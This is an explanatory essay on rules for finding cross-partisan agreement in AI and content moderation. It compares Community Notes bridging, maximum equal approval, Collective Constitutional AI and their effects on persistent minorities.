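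The second division affects which notes people see. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Using both scales would have shown who objected to the unpublished notes, but they still would not have been published, because their estimated quality was low either way. A chatbot's answer about vaccine mandates could similarly please Democrats and Republicans who trust health agencies and annoy members of both parties who don't, and a developer that compared only the two parties would miss this.

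### Did bridging do better than counting votes?

Before it adopted bridging, Twitter approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues compared the two rules in a December 2021 survey. People who saw notes selected by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. Republicans also rated the notes selected by bridging about 10 percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about 3 points.

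The 41% reduction is probably an overestimate, because the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the effect of the one chosen. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was about 26%. That survey did not test the old rule again, so bridging's advantage over it is uncertain. The larger gain among Republicans is encouraging, though, since bridging is designed to reach both sides.

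Twitter switched to the bridging rule on February 28, 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after the change. Contributors divided less cleanly into two camps afterward, although a larger share of their interactions was negative. Bridging also reached a verdict on fewer notes than the old rule would have. Independent evaluators gave higher average scores to notes from after the switch, but they judged only 160 notes, and the difference could be due to chance. Other things at Twitter changed in the same months, so the new rule may not have caused all of these differences.

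### What bridging does to a persistent minority

In principle, bridging helps a minority, because a note that only the majority likes will not appear. But X has also judged raters by whether they agree with the final result. The 2022 version of the model excluded raters whose early ratings matched notes' provisional labels less than 66% of the time. This filter and a test of the notes people had written together removed about half of all raters. In September 2022, X also began requiring new contributors to build a record of ratings that matched the outcomes before they could write notes.

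*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) argues that this second change pushed raters to conform. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 raters active both before and after the change, the correlation between how closely their viewpoints matched a note's and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

The researchers found that minority raters moved toward the majority, and that controversial posts received relatively fewer notes after the change. This fits better with people avoiding disputes they expected to lose than with people judging notes more fairly, though fairer judging could also weaken the connection between viewpoint and rating. The researchers propose giving more weight to consistent raters, even those who usually disagree with the outcome.

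An AI developer should be careful about checking reviewers against the consensus, which is a common form of quality control for annotators. A pro-life reviewer who objects to every answer that treats abortion as an open question is being consistent. If the developer renews only the contracts of reviewers who tend to agree with the panel's final verdicts, that reviewer will leave or learn to keep quiet. The panel will then agree more often, which will look like success.

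### Maximum equal approval

Under maximum equal approval, a model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. This is simpler than bridging, because the developer asks people which side they are on and measures each side's approval directly. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) described the idea before the PARETO study tested it.

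The formal version has two steps. For a prompt x, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y. The first step is to find the Pareto frontier P(x). An answer is on the frontier if no other answer gives one side more approval without giving the other side less. The second step is to pick the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

**y\* = the answer y in P(x) that minimizes |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|**

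The first step is necessary because without it, an answer that everybody hated equally would count as perfectly neutral. Grok's default answers scored 0.60 and 0.61, a gap as small as the balanced answer's, but both sides preferred the balanced answer, so on these averages Grok's are not on the frontier.

Stray and colleagues applied the definition to each issue separately. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and was the maximum equal approval answer for 12. No model's default answer achieved this on more than three. The comparison included only eight kinds of answer, and somebody could surely write better ones.

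Under this rule, even a very small minority has the same weight as the majority. This helps conservatives in a mostly liberal pool, but is harder to defend when a view has very little support. Stray and colleagues mention a method that would give a group its own side only if it is large enough. If a developer allowed four sides, any like-minded group with at least a quarter of the population would be represented. A group of 10% would be guaranteed representation only if there were ten sides, and an answer that tried to satisfy all ten would be long and probably dull.

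### Different sides on different issues

It helps to define the sides separately for each issue because most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others. Stray and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the main lines along which people's answers differ. The first line ran from liberal to conservative, but a second, unrelated line accounted for almost as much of the variation. Opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with the first line.

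A group that is outnumbered on one issue may therefore be in the majority on another. Sorting people by party puts a Republican who supports unions on the anti-union side, an error the developer can avoid by sorting them by their views on each issue. A developer with a large pool of raters can re-sort the same people for every question, so it doesn't need 20 separate panels to cover 20 issues.

Both sides can approve of an answer equally even when one side has given up more. With the balanced answer, conservatives lost 26% of their approval on abortion, while liberals lost the most on shifting money from the police to social services, at 14%. A developer could try to equalize these losses instead of the final scores, which would probably move the abortion answer in the conservative direction. Neither standard is obviously right, so choosing between them is another value choice.

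The wording of the survey question also matters. When participants judged whether an answer was "fair", the average loss from moving to a balanced answer was 2% or less, much smaller than the loss in approval. Evidently, many people can consider an answer fair even if they don't like it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to find agreement about a model's rules instead of its answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans used Polis, an online discussion tool, to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the organizers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

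Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. It then scored each statement by estimating how likely a member of each group was to agree with it and multiplying the two probabilities. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72. If 98% of one group but only 30% of the other agreed, it was 0.29, even if most participants overall were in favor. A statement that nobody in one group supported would score 0, so each group had something close to a veto.

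The organizers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The lowest-scoring statement they kept had a score of 0.723. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories tested and did about as well at math and language. The two models had a similar political lean, though the one trained on the public's constitution more often declined to give a political opinion.

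Agreement came fairly easily, partly because the principles were so general. One was that the model should choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". A conservative and a liberal can both vote for this and still disagree about whether an answer on abortion is unbiased. The organizers also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflict, which is where many of the hard value choices arise.

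*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is partly right. The scoring protects each of the two groups from the other, but it doesn't protect a minority within either group. A statement could also be accepted with the support of everyone in one group and less than three quarters of the other.

*C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. If it follows some principles only loosely, the people who voted for them have had less influence than they think. OpenAI's 2025 survey about its Model Spec does not answer that question either.

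*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied bridging outside AI development, to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It used the Community Notes formula with "agree" in place of "helpful". The Israeli-Palestinian conflict is harder than most, but peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for common ground, and a panel of party loyalists might find much less.

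### What each rule offers a minority

| Rule | What wins | What a persistent minority gets | What happens if the sides can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The highest average score | Influence in proportion to its numbers | The larger side usually prevails |
| Majority vote | The most votes | Possibly nothing | The larger side wins |
| A veto for each side | Whatever nobody blocks | Protection, if it counts as a side | No decision |
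| Bridging | Approval that viewpoint can't explain | A say, if it is large enough to shape the scale | No note |
| Maximum equal approval | The highest approval the sides can share | Equal weight, if it counts as a side | An answer that both sides may dislike |

For individual answers, maximum equal approval looks like the best starting point, because it always produces an answer and doesn't depend on how many people each side sends. Bridging is a good alternative if the developer has a very large crowd and doesn't know what divides it.

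All these rules depend on honest votes, and dishonest reviewers can manipulate the result. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X has deployed protections against this. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes a formula designed to resist manipulation better. A panel of named reviewers is less vulnerable to manipulation than an open crowd, because the developer knows who they are and can ask them to explain an odd rating.

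### Approval is not truth or justice

An answer can please both sides and still be wrong. Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect the rule to push models toward accuracy, since each side will object to the other's misleading arguments.

They acknowledge that the second reply is a hypothesis. It fails when both sides believe the same falsehood, which is another reason to have specialists check the facts first.

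A harder objection is that requiring equal approval from both sides can be unjust. In 1955, an answer about racial segregation in American schools would have had to treat segregation as a respectable position to win equal approval. Critics of formal equality argue that treating a powerful group and a powerless one equally preserves the existing order. Stray and colleagues answer that the less powerful side is often a minority, which gains when both sides get equal weight. They add that people disagree about who has the power, and that a source everyone trusts is valuable because otherwise each side will rely on its own.

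These are good reasons to use the rule by default, but they don't make its results just. Black Americans in 1955 would have gained from being given the same weight as the white majority, but the result would still have been a compromise about their rights. Stray and colleagues accept that there are limits, such as incitement to violence. A developer should write down its own limits in advance, because it will be tempted to add new ones whenever it dislikes a result.

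Stray argues that developers should not try to avoid these problems by training a model never to influence anyone's politics. People sometimes ought to change their minds, and a model trained to prevent that would have to hide good arguments or even lie.

### When the two sides split

Bridging works least well on the most divisive subjects. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos analyzed, X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) mentions researchers who think that bridging cannot moderate the most polarized posts, perhaps by design.

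It is defensible for Community Notes to show no note when the two sides disagree, because a note that only one side accepted would look like a partisan attack. But a chatbot has to respond. Maximum equal approval always picks an answer, but the best one available may satisfy nobody. One participant who saw a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin".

A developer could require a minimum from each side, for example 0.5. If no answer met it, the developer would ask for new drafts instead of publishing the least bad answer. If the new drafts also failed, the model could explain what the two sides disagree about and point to the best statement of each view. This may not be necessary on abortion, since at least one answer met the minimum with both sides.

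### Disagreement worth keeping

Every rule discussed here produces a single verdict, which hides how much the reviewers disagreed. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone was indifferent, or that half the panel loved the answer and half hated it. Forum AI's judges, which aim at the central tendency of expert opinion, have the same limitation.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that developers should often preserve disagreement instead of removing it. Dissenters may know something the others don't, and disagreement among competent people is itself a reason to be less confident in the verdict. They stress that this applies to factual questions as well as political ones. They also advise collecting people's reasons along with their ratings, because reasons help others judge whether an objection is sound.

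Some disagreements come from careless reading or vague instructions and aren't worth the time it takes to record and discuss them. A developer also has to release a model eventually, but it can record disagreements and still make a decision, as courts do when they publish dissents.

For the abortion answer, a useful record would include each side's score, the sentence each side objected to most, and the reviewers' reasons in their own words. The average score alone is not enough, because it can be the same for objections that need different responses. Suppose the pro-life reviewers gave the answer a low score because it left out their main argument. The developer could add the argument and ask them again. If they gave it the same score because it presented the pro-choice case at all, no rewording would help, and the developer would have to defend its policy of presenting both sides.
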